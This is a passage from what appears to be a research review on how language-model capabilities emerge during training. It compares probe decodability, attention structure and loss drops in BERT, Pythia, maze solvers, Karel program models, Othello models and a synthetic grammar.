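The order of the onsets alone leaves several explanations open. The attention structure might help to produce grammatical ability, some other development might produce both, or the structure might be an unnecessary by-product. The suppression runs are evidence against the by-product explanation, because grammatical ability suffered when the structure could not form. When Chen and colleagues shifted the structure onset to earlier or later steps, the capabilities onset still came after it, which adds to this evidence.

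Like Şahin and colleagues' experiment on induction, the penalty acts during training, so it tests what the network needs in order to learn.

However, the network may need something less specific than specialised heads. The penalty applies to strong attention between linked words in any head, specialised or not. Many BLiMP tests depend on such links, for example between a verb and its subject, so the penalty obstructs the network's most direct way of comparing them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the true cause could be something closely associated with the structure they measured. A control that penalised attention between equally many unrelated words would help separate the effect of losing syntactic links from the effect of restricting attention in general. Şahin and colleagues made the equivalent distinction for induction with a control that used randomly chosen tokens.

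More syntactic structure also does not mean better grammar. Across the 25 MultiBERTs, Chen and colleagues found no significant correlation between UAS and either loss or BLiMP accuracy. These models all averaged about 0.83 or 0.84 on BLiMP, so there was little variation for UAS to explain. But *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compared 32 more varied models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the accuracy of syntactic probes did not explain their BLiMP performance either. These results would fit a threshold, where the network needs some syntactic attention but a higher UAS adds little beyond that point. Consistent with this, the capabilities onset came before UAS had levelled off in the runs that promoted the structure.

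The effect on the loss is more limited than the effect on grammar. Without the structure, the loss fell more gradually but still came within 0.25 nats of the ordinary value by step 100,000. The structure therefore seems to affect when and how steeply the loss falls more than how far it eventually falls.

### One large breakthrough or several small ones

In an appendix, Chen and colleagues question whether the ordinary loss drop is a single event. At the structure onset, ordinary models became better at predicting hidden tokens from segments of every length, apparently all at once. The suppressed models improved on the longest segments first, then on successively shorter ones. Each improvement was abrupt, but the loss on the full validation set declined smoothly after the initial bend.

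The contrast may come from the spacing of the checkpoints. The researchers saved them less often later in training, when the ordinary models' structure onset occurs. Five breakthroughs 1,000 steps apart, for example, could all fall between two checkpoints 5,000 steps apart and look like one. The ordinary models might therefore have gone through a similar sequence too quickly for the checkpoints to record.

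The suppressed models can't settle this, because the penalty may have changed the order in which they learned things as well as the speed. They do show that a smooth average loss can contain several abrupt changes, which researchers can find only by looking at particular kinds of examples. The main result for the ordinary models is that the attention structure and the loss drop start together, to within the spacing of the checkpoints. It is still unclear whether the structure accounts for the whole drop or is one of several changes during it. No one appears to have repeated the BERT experiment with closely spaced checkpoints around the drop.

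### Evidence from models that predict the next token

The closest replication uses autoregressive models, which predict each token only from the ones before it. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) studied why, early in training, language models' predictions stop getting better at matching human reading times. They measured UAS and BLiMP in three Pythia models and in small GPT-2 models that they trained. They dated the rise in each score to the first checkpoint at which it exceeded a fixed threshold, because this date is less sensitive to small fluctuations than the date of the sharpest bend.

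In the Pythia models, UAS passed the threshold at around 512 million tokens, and BLiMP accuracy rose suddenly right afterwards. The order was less clear in the small GPT-2 models, where some grammatical ability came before the attention structure. Their BLiMP accuracy had been rising since about 4 million tokens, paused between 32 and 64 million while UAS rose, and then climbed again.

Aoyama and Wilcox also adapted the penalty and applied it to two-layer GPT-2 models. Without the penalty, UAS rose abruptly between 16 and 64 million tokens. With λ = 0.001 it rose briefly and then declined to almost zero, and with λ = 0.01 it hardly rose. From that window on, models trained with a stronger penalty had lower BLiMP accuracy. This supports the idea that grammatical ability depends on syntactic attention in a second kind of model, although the models were tiny. The comparison was between UAS and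 BLiMP, so it does not show whether either changed when the aggregate loss dropped.

In a study of one grammatical rule, the ability appeared somewhat later than the rise in UAS. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Pythia models choose "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". It used ten training runs of the 410-million-parameter model and one of the 1-billion-parameter model. Up to step 512, every model got less than 2% of the pairs right. By step 2,000, the ten smaller models had a median accuracy of 96.9%. A Pythia step covers about 2 million tokens, so the rise in UAS at 512 million tokens corresponds to roughly step 250.

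Part of that delay comes from the scoring. A model had to get both sentences in a pair right, and the early models always preferred the singular verb, so they got half the sentences right but none of the pairs. Agreement accuracy also rises during the period when Pythia's induction heads form, around step 1,000. The order of events in these models therefore can't show that syntactic attention, rather than some other new circuit, made agreement possible.

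The circuit behind subject-verb agreement kept changing after the behaviour had stabilised. Yao and colleagues ranked neurons by their importance at the subject and counted how many they needed to control at least half of the model's preference for the correct verb. This count generally shrank during the first half of training, but unevenly. In the larger model, it was 42 at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. Early in training, two attention heads carried information to the verb about whether the subject was singular or plural, and a different head did so later. The larger model's accuracy was 99.0% at step 2,000 and 94.8% at the end. The onset of an ability therefore shows when the first working version of a circuit formed, but researchers may find a different version in the finished model.

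### Whether finished models still use syntactic heads

An attention pattern can also persist after it stops being useful. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, studied four heads in GPT-2 that attend from verbs to their subjects more reliably than they would by always attending to a fixed position. In sentences such as "The woman by the window is", they forced these heads to attend only to "window". If the heads determined what the model treats as the subject, the model should then assign higher probability to continuations that suit a window, such as "dusty", than to ones that suit a woman, such as "amused".

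They measured this preference on a scale where 1 means that the model continues as if "woman" were the only noun, and 0 as if "window" were. The average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly continued as if the woman were the subject. The effect on the pairs of continuations was not reliably larger than the effect of redirecting four random heads, which was larger in 12.3% of the simulations. On a second measure, which used the model's predictions for every possible next word, random heads had a larger effect in only 3.5% of the simulations. This is weak evidence that the syntactic heads have a special role. The experiment used 48 sentences, all with the same structure.

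Other heads may matter more. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that amplifying the output of three heads in Pythia 1B improved or maintained BLiMP accuracy. For subject-verb agreement, all the gains came from sentences with a distracting phrase between the subject and the verb. The two studies used different models and interventions, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

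Timkey and Linzen suggest that GPT-2 may represent the subject redundantly, or that the heads may have been more important earlier in training and persisted after becoming less important. The second explanation would fit the suppression experiments on BERT, where the structure was necessary for learning grammar. GPT-2's intermediate checkpoints are not public, but the same test on Pythia's checkpoints could show whether the influence of such heads peaks when grammatical ability first appears and then declines.

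## Mazes, robot programs and Othello: state decodability and performance during training

Attention patterns like those in BERT show which words a network compares, but not what it records about the situation the text describes. In artificial worlds, researchers can compute the full world state at every step, train probes to decode it at each checkpoint, and compare the probes' accuracy with the network's performance. One group has done this with mazes and another with programs for a simulated robot. In both cases the state became easier to decode as performance improved, but neither group tested during training whether one depended on the other.

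### Reading a maze from a single token

Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, trained transformers to find the shortest path through mazes on a small square grid. Each maze is a text in four parts: an adjacency list, the origin, the target and the path, cell by cell. The adjacency list names, in random order, every pair of neighbouring cells with an opening between them. Every cell has its own token, and the token for (2,3) doesn't indicate that this cell is next to (2,4). At test time, the network receives everything up to a marker called PATH_START and generates the path.

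The maze is less hidden than an Othello board, because the text states every opening. But the openings are scattered over a long list, and a network could gather them into one map. To look for such a map, the researchers probed the residual stream, the vector that a transformer updates from layer to layer, at PATH_START. This token comes after the whole description of the maze. For each cell (x, y), direction d and layer l, they fitted a vector p and predicted a wall whenever

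R_l · p_l(x, y, d) > 0.5,

where R_l is the residual stream at layer l. A 6×6 maze needs 144 such probes per layer, all reading the same vector.

The researchers focused on two networks. One had about 1.2 million parameters and trained only on forkless mazes, whose corridors never branch. The other had about 9.6 million parameters and trained on mazes with many forks. On new 6×6 mazes with forks, the larger network produced the exact correct path 82.4% of the time and the smaller one 24.2%. The smaller network's path still ended at the target 94.5% of the time, often by going through walls.

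In the network trained on forking mazes, the probes worked best at layer 2, with an average accuracy above 90%. Part of that accuracy is free, because the 24 outer walls of a 6×6 maze are always there. If there is exactly one route between any two cells, 35 of the 60 possible inner openings exist. Guessing "wall" for every outer side and "open" for every inner one would then be right for 94 of the 144 probes, or 65%. With accuracy q on the inner walls, the average is

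1/6 + (5/6) q,

so an average of 90% means 88% on the inner walls. The outer walls raise the whole probe curve but do not change when it rises, since they add the same amount at every checkpoint.

### Maze decodability across checkpoints

Ivanitskiy and colleagues then trained new sets of probes at checkpoints of both networks. In the network trained on forking mazes, decodability improved fastest in the same periods as performance. The network trained on forkless mazes never formed a clear linear representation of the maze. The researchers call this "suggestive but incomplete evidence" that the representation has a causal role. In the peer-reviewed version, *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2024), Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues report that the formation of the representations "coincides with a sharp increase in generalization performance". In the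 2023 version, the researchers compare the change to grokking, in which accuracy on new examples jumps long after a network has fitted its training examples.

The match is between the steepest parts of two curves in one network, so it does not show which change began first. The researchers also did not block or promote the representation during training, whereas Chen and colleagues did this with syntactic attention in BERT.

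The forkless network is an imperfect control. It may lack a map because a network that only follows corridors has little need for one, but any of several other differences between the two networks could also explain this. The forkless network differed in size and in the amount of training data. Its training loss covered every token, including the randomly ordered list, while the other network's loss covered only the path. It was also weak on forkless mazes, with 38.3% of paths exactly right.

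In a wider sweep over many networks, decodability and performance were even more weakly linked. The maze could be decoded from the best networks, but some others performed well without a decodable maze. Good performance therefore does not seem to require a linear representation of the maze at PATH_START, although these other networks may have stored the maze elsewhere or in a nonlinear form.

The checkpoint comparison also uses performance, not the loss. Like the score for fully correct twelve-bit outputs in the parity study, a score for whole paths exaggerates moderate gains. If a path has ten steps with independent errors, raising the accuracy per step from 90% to 98% raises the share of perfect paths from 35% to 82%. The loss averages over the steps, so it could fall much more evenly. In the forkless network, the loss would be a particularly poor guide to performance because part of it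 comes from the random order of the adjacency list, which no network can predict.

### What trained maze solvers use

The causal evidence came a year later, and only for networks that had finished training. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, studied two networks with about 19 million parameters each, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. In the adjacency list, a semicolon follows each pair of connected cells. Some attention heads in the first layer attend from the semicolon to the two cells and gather information about them at the semicolon's position.

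The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders, which express an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. They found features that each represent one connection in the maze. When they switched on the feature for a connection that the maze did not have, the network could write a path through the wall there. Adding connections worked more reliably than removing them.

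One of the two networks represented each connection with two features, one specific to that connection and one that appeared at semicolons in general. Switching on the specific feature changed the path as intended in 35% of cases. Spies and colleagues think this pairing explains why earlier attempts to redirect such networks with linear probes failed, because pushing along the probe's direction also disturbs the general feature. Removing connections never worked in this network, but the test was uninformative because the prompts had to include an extra connection to remove, which made them longer than the network could handle.

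These results show that trained networks can use a stored maze, but they do not confirm that the map in the checkpoint study was used. The causal features were at the semicolons, right after the first layer, whereas the earlier probes read PATH_START. A network could take the connections directly from the semicolons without using any map at PATH_START. The map also does not help predict the token after PATH_START, because that token is always the origin, which the network can copy from the prompt.

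### Robot programs and their intermediate states

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a language model on programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around a grid with obstacles and markers. They generated 500,000 random programs, each a plain sequence of 6 to 10 operations chosen from five: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. They ran each program on five random 8×8 grids. Each training text contained the five starting grids with their final grids, followed by the program. It left out the grids in between, which are the world states the network would have to infer.

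They trained a 350-million-parameter transformer on these texts. To test it, they gave it new pairs of grids and had it write a program. A program counts as correct if it turns all five starting grids into the right final grids. The share of correct programs, which Jin and Rinard call generative accuracy, reached 92.4%.

The researchers trained the network for about 76,000 steps. Every 4,000 steps, they recorded its activations, averaged over layers, while it wrote programs. They also executed each partial program to find the robot's resulting state. Their probes predicted the direction the robot faced, its position relative to its starting point and whether an obstacle was in front of it. The decodability score is the geometric mean of the three accuracies.

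Jin and Rinard divide training into three phases. The perplexity in the table below is the exponential of the average loss per token on the programs in held-out texts.

| Part of training | Programs the network writes | Generative accuracy | Perplexity on programs | Decodability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 50% | Often highly repetitive | About 10% | On a plateau from about 20% of training | Very noisy |
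| 50% to 75% | Increasingly varied | Rises from 10% to 25% | Falls | Reaches its minimum |
| 75% to 100% | About as varied as before | Rises from 25% to over 90% | Continues to fall at the same rate | Rises steadily |

The loss on programs therefore dropped from its plateau while the state was still hard to decode. In the last quarter, decodability and generative accuracy rose together, but the perplexity curve had no new bend. Someone looking only at that curve would have placed the main change in the middle of training, when the network was learning what typical programs look like.

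Generative accuracy can rise much faster than the loss falls because different programs often do the same thing. For example, three left turns equal one right turn. Any program that works counts as correct, but the loss depends only on the probability the network gives to the program in the text, and which equivalent version appears there is partly chance. As training continued, the network's programs became shorter on average than the reference programs, even as more of them worked.

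Over the second half of training, regressing generative accuracy on decodability gives an R² of 0.904 for linear probes, 0.886 for probes with one hidden layer and 0.821 for probes with two. These values are high, but any two quantities that rise over the same period will be strongly correlated. For example, t and t² have an R² of 0.95 for whole numbers t from 1 to 9, and half of this run contains only nine or ten snapshots. The correlation is therefore evidence that accuracy and decodability grew over the same period, but not that they started growing at the same time.

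### Separating the network's knowledge from the probe's

As with Othello, the probe itself might be computing the state, in this case from a stored record of the starting grid and the operations so far. Jin and Rinard tested this by changing what the operations mean. One version swaps the meanings of "turn left" and "turn right". Another, which they call adversarial, gives all five operations new meanings. The researchers kept the network's activations, executed the same programs under the new rules and trained new probes to predict the resulting states. If the activations held only a record of the operations, a probe should apply the new rules as easily as the old ones. The table gives the decodability of the current state at the end of training, in percent.

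| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All operations reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The probes are most accurate with the original meanings in every row, so not all of their accuracy comes from a neutral record. The swapped version is the better-matched comparison because the robot turns as often as it does under the original rules. Under the fully reassigned rules, four of the five operations turn the robot, compared with two originally, which may make its direction harder to predict from any record. Accuracy is only 1.7 to 5.9 percentage points lower for the swapped version, but these gaps probably understate what the network encodes. Without obstacles, swapping left and right mirrors the real route, so a probe can work out much of the swapped state from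 the real one.

The control also helps show when the state representation formed. It provides a baseline, like the disc-placement one that Garg built for Othello, but this baseline changes with each checkpoint because the network writes the programs on which the probes are tested. About 20% of the way through training, the network answered every task with the same nine "pick up marker" operations. Probes can score well on such programs because the robot never moves. Probes for the swapped meanings did equally well, so the gap between the two scores was close to zero. The gap was still around zero in the middle phase and became clearly positive around the start of the last phase. By this measure, the state representation formed well after the loss on programs had begun to fall.

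Jin and Rinard also checked whether the network was recalling states from its training texts. The training programs had at least six operations, so the texts never showed the result of a shorter one, but the probes could still decode states after one to five operations. A probe with two hidden layers decoded the robot's position with 93.3% accuracy after one operation and 62.9% after eight, which fits step-by-step tracking with accumulating errors. The evidence was weaker when the researchers blanked out the final grids and fed the network the reference programs. The probes' advantage on the original meanings over the swapped ones then shrank to less than one percentage point for every probe. This is a hard test of whether the network can interpret a program without knowing its goal, because it had seen nothing similar in training.

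### When decodability and performance separate

Decodability can also keep rising until it is well above the model's performance. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* tracked a pairing given in the prompt, with six possible answers, through every public checkpoint of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. The probe's score rose from 0.261 to 0.972, while the model's accuracy reached only 0.610. At the last checkpoint, the probe found the right answer in 95.3% of the trials the model got wrong.

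The two onsets did not differ reliably. The estimated lag was about 15% in step number, with a 95% interval from 21% in one direction to 63% in the other. The probe already beat its baseline at the first checkpoint, so the data do not show when its rise began. The two curves clearly differ in how far they climb. Being able to decode a state from a network therefore does not guarantee that the network can use that state to answer, even late in training.

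### Why a state feature can form without helping the next prediction

The map at PATH_START does not help to predict the next token, much like the Othello squares that have no effect on the legal next moves. Rofin and colleagues traced such features to later positions and shared weights by splitting the training signal into three parts. Take the vector r at position i in one layer, and let L_j be the loss on the prediction made at position j. Write ∇L_j for its gradient and ∇*L_j for the gradient computed while treating r as a constant. The total gradient is then

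∇L = (∇L_i − ∇*L_i) + Σ_{j>i} (∇L_j − ∇*L_j) + Σ_j ∇*L_j.

The first term is the direct part, which trains r to help the prediction at its own position. The sum over later positions is the pre-cached part, which reaches r through attention. The last sum is the shared part, which changes the weights that compute r without passing through r.

For example, suppose r contains a feature f, a number that starts at 0 and has no effect on the prediction at position i. One later prediction uses f through attention, with loss ½(1 − f)². The direct gradient for f is zero, but the later loss contributes −(1 − f), so gradient descent pushes f toward 1. The loss at position i doesn't change, and in a sequence of 60 predictions the average loss falls by only 0.5/60, or about 0.008. So a flat loss at the position where a probe reads a feature is not evidence that the feature is useless.

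The previous-token head in the induction circuit also computes information that is useful mainly at later positions. Rofin and colleagues built a toy task with this structure. The network sees ten random tokens from an alphabet of three and must then produce the token that most often followed "A". To do this, it has to compute at each early position whether the preceding token was "A", although this doesn't help predict the next random token.

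They compared ordinary training with myopic training, a method from *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024). A myopic network can still read earlier positions, but the loss at one position sends no gradient back through what it reads from them. This removes the pre-cached part. On the toy task, ordinary networks got the first answer right 99% of the time and myopic ones 76%. On a simpler task, naming the most frequent token, both reached 100%, because one attention step is enough and earlier positions don't need to compute anything in advance.

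The maze map fits this account. It cannot help predict the origin, so its training signal presumably came from later path tokens that use it, or from weights that were also useful at other positions. Training a maze solver myopically could help distinguish these two explanations.

### Othello with and without the signal from later moves

Rofin and colleagues also estimated how the pre-cached part of the training signal, which comes from later moves, influenced the representation of squares in Othello. Its influence was positive for squares that don't affect the legal next moves (95% interval 0.55 to 3.05). For squares that do affect them, the interval included zero (−1.99 to 0.66). This signal therefore seems to matter most for squares that aren't needed to predict the next move. Even for those squares, the estimated influence of the shared weights was larger.

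The researchers also trained a six-layer transformer on about five million random games, once in the ordinary way and once myopically. Myopic training was much less stable, and the resulting network had higher loss and lower accuracy than the ordinary one. Linear probes also recovered the board much less well from its activations, as one would expect if later moves help to train the board representation.

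The comparison doesn't show whether the myopic network predicts moves badly because it represents the board poorly, or whether blocking the gradients damaged both its board representation and other computations. The researchers trained each network only once, for 5,000 steps, and probed it after training, so the result doesn't show when the deficits appeared. Comparing the networks at checkpoints where they have the same loss would show whether the myopic network represents the board worse than its predictions would suggest.

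In a small language model, a large difference in loss came with almost no difference in how well probes could decode grammatical features. Rofin and colleagues trained four-layer networks on simple children's stories, with ten random seeds. The myopic networks ended with a loss of 3.29 nats, compared with 2.53 for ordinary ones, but probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about equally well on both. The gap of 0.76 nats is far larger than most loss drops late in training, though its size may be specific to such tiny networks, which trained for only 1,000 steps. Wu and colleagues found much less pre-caching in language models about the size of GPT-2 than in a synthetic task designed to require it, and more in larger language models.

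## A synthetic grammar whose loss plateaus can be calculated in advance

When a network trains on sentences from an artificial grammar, researchers can calculate in advance how far the loss should fall once the network encodes a given feature. They know every rule of the grammar, so they can work out the best possible prediction for a network that uses only part of the sentence. Nobody could do this in most of the experiments so far. Cagnetta and Wyart developed the method for a simple family of grammars in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (2024). Parley extended it to a grammar with ambiguous sentences and probed transformers for the grammar's hidden symbols at four points in training.

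### Counting the tokens that fit

The grammars in Cagnetta and Wyart's random hierarchy model generate each sentence from a tree of hidden symbols. In the simplest version, the top symbol expands into a pair of symbols, each of which expands into another pair, and so on down to the tokens. Each symbol has m allowed pairs, drawn at random, and no two symbols share a pair, so anyone who knows the rules can identify a symbol from its pair. After three rounds of expansion, a sentence has eight tokens, and the network has to predict the eighth from the other seven.

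Suppose each level has v = 32 symbols with m = 8 pairs each, so the grammar allows 256 of the 1,024 possible pairs. Guessing uniformly among the 32 tokens gives a loss of ln 32, or 3.47 nats. Token 7 narrows the choices for token 8, because the two must form an allowed pair. The true token always fits, and each of the other 31 has about a one-quarter chance of fitting, which leaves 8.7 candidates on average. The logarithm of this average, 2.17 nats, is an upper bound on the loss.

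Tokens 5 and 6 affect token 8 only through the hidden symbol above them. Once a network has identified this symbol, it can rule out most candidates for the symbol above tokens 7 and 8, because the two symbols must also form an allowed pair. This leaves an average of 3.1 candidates for token 8 and lowers the bound to 1.13 nats. The symbol above tokens 1 to 4 has the same effect one level higher and lowers the bound to 0.54 nats. With each higher-level symbol it identifies, the network can use a longer stretch of the sentence for prediction.

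A network could also exploit the longer context by memorising which token follows each sequence, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. Grouping is cheaper. Pairs with the same parent have the same correlations with the last token, so a network can treat them as interchangeable once it has enough data to measure those correlations. For the ℓ-th step in the loss, Cagnetta and Wyart estimate that this takes about

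P_ℓ = v m^(2ℓ−1) / (1 − m/v)

training sentences. In the example, that is about 340, 22,000 and 1.4 million. The loss of their transformers fell in steps at roughly these sizes.

They also tested internal activations, using convolutional networks whose layers they matched to the levels of the tree. They altered sentences in two ways, by choosing a new expansion for a hidden symbol or by replacing the symbol itself. An activation that encodes only the symbol should change when the symbol does, but not when only its expansion does. The activations acquired this property at the same training-set sizes as the steps in the loss. However, these curves are plotted against training-set size rather than training time, so they don't show when a network learns a symbol within a single run.

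### Groups of two or three

Phrases in real languages vary in length, so a reader also has to work out where one ends and the next begins. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) adds this problem by letting each symbol expand into two or three others. The rules of its grammars allow a fraction f of all possible pairs and the same fraction of all possible triples. Parley's later experiments use one such grammar with v = 8, f = 1/4 and three rounds of expansion. Each symbol can expand into any of fv = 2 pairs or fv² = 16 triples, so 16 of the 64 possible pairs and 128 of the 512 possible triples are grammatical.

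Each pair and each triple still has only one parent, but a pair can also occur inside a triple. If "abc" and "bc" are both grammatical, a sentence ending in "abc" may end with that triple, or with the pair "bc" after a group that ends in "a". Parley and colleagues call this local ambiguity. At f = 1/4, a reader who knows all the rules can almost always resolve it from the rest of the sentence.

Parley trained GPT-2-style transformers on sentences from this grammar, with pairs and triples equally likely at every expansion. Only the prediction of the last token counted toward the loss. He tested the networks on sentences in which all 13 expansions are triples. These have 27 tokens, and the network reads the first 26. One in 2^13 = 8,192 training sentences has this shape. There are about 3.6 × 10^16 possible sentences of this shape, and the network had seen about 270 million sentences of any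 shape by the last checkpoint Parley probed, so it could not have memorised the answers.

The calculated plateaus therefore apply to the loss on one rare kind of sentence. The average loss over the training data combines 1,872 tree shapes, and its steps may be less distinct.

### From 2.08 to 0.69 nats

A network that guesses uniformly has a loss of ln 8, or 2.08 nats. The network first learns to use only tokens 25 and 26. Typically, two of the eight possible last tokens complete an allowed triple with them, and two complete an allowed pair with token 26 alone. The two patterns are about equally common in training, so the best prediction gives each candidate a probability of one quarter, or one half if it fits both patterns.

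In a test sentence, the correct token always completes a triple, and with probability f = 1/4 it also completes a pair. The expected loss is therefore

(3/4) ln 4 + (1/4) ln 2 ≈ 1.21 nats.

Parley's general formula for this plateau, ln(vf) + (1 − f) ln 2, gives the same value. The network's loss in the initial stage agreed well with this value.

If the network could tell that the sentence ends in a genuine triple, it could discard the candidates that only complete a pair. This would leave two tokens and a loss of ln(vf) = ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The network can tell by checking whether tokens 22 to 24 also form an allowed triple, because a sentence seldom ends in two allowed triples by coincidence (the probability is on the order of f³, or 1/64). The loss would be 0.52 nats lower than without this knowledge, which is the information bound on the loss drop from learning the shape of the last group.

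Both formulas assume that vf is large, but in this grammar it is only 2. Without that simplification, the equations behind them give about 1.31 nats for the upper plateau and 0.91 for the lower. Parley compared the simplified formula for the upper plateau with simulated grammars and found close agreement, perhaps because its approximations partly cancel. The actual lower plateau may be somewhat above 0.69 nats. The predicted drop is between 0.4 and 0.5 nats with or without the simplification.

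### Plateaus for deeper symbols

To do better, the network has to narrow down the hidden symbol above the last triple. In a test sentence, its siblings are the symbols above tokens 19 to 21 and tokens 22 to 24, and the three must form an allowed triple one level up. About two candidates for the last symbol then fit, for the same reason that about two tokens fit at the bottom level. The expected number of candidates for the last token becomes

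N₂ = 1 + 7 × (16 × 2 − 1) / 511 ≈ 1.42.

The two candidate symbols allow 16 triples each, or 31 besides the true one, out of 511 other possible triples. Each of the seven tokens other than the true one therefore has a 31/511 chance of completing an allowed triple. Including the true token, an average of 1 + 7 × 31/511 ≈ 1.42 tokens fit, so the loss is about ln 1.42, or 0.35 nats.

Replacing 2 with 1.42 gives 1.30 candidates and a loss of 0.26 nats for a network that also uses tokens 1 to 18. The deepest symbols therefore lower the loss by only about 0.09 nats, and a fourth level would lower it by about another 0.02.

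This calculation takes the tree shape as known, but Parley's networks have to infer it. The best possible prediction without that knowledge comes from the inside-outside algorithm, a standard method for grammars of this kind. Its inside pass starts from the tokens and works upward. For every stretch of the sentence and every hidden symbol z, it computes

M[z] = P(tokens inside the stretch | z).

The outside pass then works from the top down and computes

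O[z] = P(tokens outside the stretch, z).

Dividing O[z] at the missing token's position by its sum over all z gives the probability that the token is z. The algorithm covers all the tree shapes without listing them, because different shapes share many of the same stretches.

To calculate the intermediate plateau, Parley restricted the algorithm to the two lowest levels of rules. He replaced the rules above them with an average over all possible grammars, which makes all pairs equally likely and all triples equally likely. The upper part of the tree then gives almost no information about the missing token. The resulting loss was practically the same as when the tree shape is known. With f = 1/4, the rules usually determine the shape of the relevant part of the tree, so ambiguity no longer raises the loss. The network still needs a more complicated computation to reach this loss than it would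 if the shape were known.

### Which symbols the probes could read

Parley chose one checkpoint to represent each plateau. At every layer of each checkpoint, he trained new linear probes on activations from 32,768 all-triple sentences and tested them on other sentences. The probes predicted three hidden symbols, those above tokens 1 to 9, 19 to 21, and 22 to 24. They predicted each symbol from the activation at the last token below it (position 9, 21 or 24), because a causal transformer's activations at earlier positions cannot depend on all the tokens below the symbol. This choice also draws on *How Transformers Represent Hierarchies*, which found parsing information in the activations of transformers trained on other grammars.

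The table uses Parley's names for the stages and the simplified plateau values. The values for stages 2 and 3 come from the counting formula.

| Stage | Predicted loss (nats) | Context that helps | Checkpoint (step) | Symbols the probes could read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 1.21 | Tokens 25–26 | 1,024 | None of the three |
| 1b | 0.69 | Tokens 25–26, with evidence that they belong to a triple | 16,384 | Above 22–24 |
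| 2 | 0.35 | Tokens 19–26 | 262,144 | Above 22–24 and 19–21 |
| 3 | 0.26 | All 26 tokens | 2,097,152 | All three |

In stage 1b, the network represents the symbol above tokens 22 to 24 but not the one above tokens 19 to 21, which explains why the loss stops at an intermediate level. The nearer triple is evidence that the sentence also ends in a triple, but it barely narrows down which symbol is above that last triple. If only one sibling is known, any given candidate still has a 90% chance (1 − 0.75⁸) of fitting into at least one allowed triple. The network needs both siblings to rule out most candidates, and it represents the second one in stage 2.

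The drop between stages 1a and 1b thus only requires the network to detect that tokens 22 to 24 form some allowed triple, while the probe tests for the symbol that produced it. The network could learn both at once by finding the matching rule, or it could recognise allowed triples first and identify their symbols later, during the plateau. A second probe could test this by classifying groups as allowed or not allowed. It would need other sentences, because tokens 22 to 24 always form an allowed triple in the ones Parley used for probing.

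In transformers with 6 and 12 layers, the symbol above tokens 1 to 9 was readable from about the middle layer onward. Parley also trained probes to predict the last token from each layer and found that the prediction gradually improved through the second half of the network, but in the early stages it reached its final quality after a few layers. A deep symbol could therefore form before the loss drops, if it becomes readable in the middle of the network before the later layers can use it.

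Three-layer transformers may offer a way to test this. When Parley trained them on sentences of varying shape, they did not fully reach the lowest plateau in about 10 million steps, even when he widened them to match the six-layer model's parameter count. They did reach it when all their training sentences had the same shape. Probing the unsuccessful networks for the symbol above tokens 1 to 9 would show whether they fail to form it or form it but cannot use it.

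### How closely the probes date each symbol

The probes show which symbols correspond to which plateau, but the checkpoints are too far apart to determine the order of events around a drop. The step number increases 16-fold from the first checkpoint to the second, 16-fold again to the third, and 8-fold to the fourth. For example, the symbol above tokens 19 to 21 became readable and the loss fell to the next plateau between steps 16,384 and 262,144.

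Parley notes that the exact location of a checkpoint within its stage does not change the results qualitatively. If that holds across a whole plateau, the symbols must form close to the drops. The order of events within each drop would still be unknown, and a qualitative comparison could miss a probe score that rises gradually along a plateau.

All three symbols became readable in the predicted interval. If each had become readable in a random one of the three intervals between checkpoints, this would have happened with a probability of 1/27, or 3.7%. But networks often learn local patterns before distant ones, so the general order is not very surprising. Comparing the symbols above tokens 19 to 21 and 22 to 24 is more informative. They are at the same level of the tree and follow the same rules, so a network that learned those rules for all positions at once would make both readable together.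 Instead, the network formed the symbol above tokens 22 to 24 earlier, at the stage where it is useful according to the calculation. Its position closer to the end of the sentence may also have made it easier to learn for other reasons.

Parley compares probe scores across checkpoints but does not compare them with a baseline like the one Garg built for Othello. Guessing a symbol from the last token of its triple alone would be right about a quarter of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing among the eight symbols. This is because each token occurs in about 16 allowed triples, which the random rules divide unevenly among the symbols. Part of the score for the symbols above single triples could therefore reflect stored tokens. This matters more for the score at any one checkpoint than for a large rise between two.

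All the experiments use a single grammar. Parley points out that the best possible losses differ little between random grammars with the same parameters, so the plateau heights should be similar for other such grammars. The time a network takes to leave a plateau and the order in which its symbols form could still vary between grammars.

Training on only the last token probably also affects the result. In ordinary next-token training, the symbol above tokens 19 to 21 would help predict tokens 22 to 24 as well as the end of the sentence, and both symbols might form at the same time. The loss would also average over many positions, each with its own plateaus, so the loss curve would probably look smoother.

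Parley also did not intervene during training. *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (2025) did, on a task in which four-layer transformers learn hidden rules for transforming stones. It froze one layer at a time from a chosen epoch onward. When the freeze began in certain periods, it delayed the later stages of learning and sometimes prevented them. Researchers could freeze individual layers just before a loss drop in the grammar task to see which parts of the network still have to change for the drop to occur.

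### Evidence from more closely spaced checkpoints

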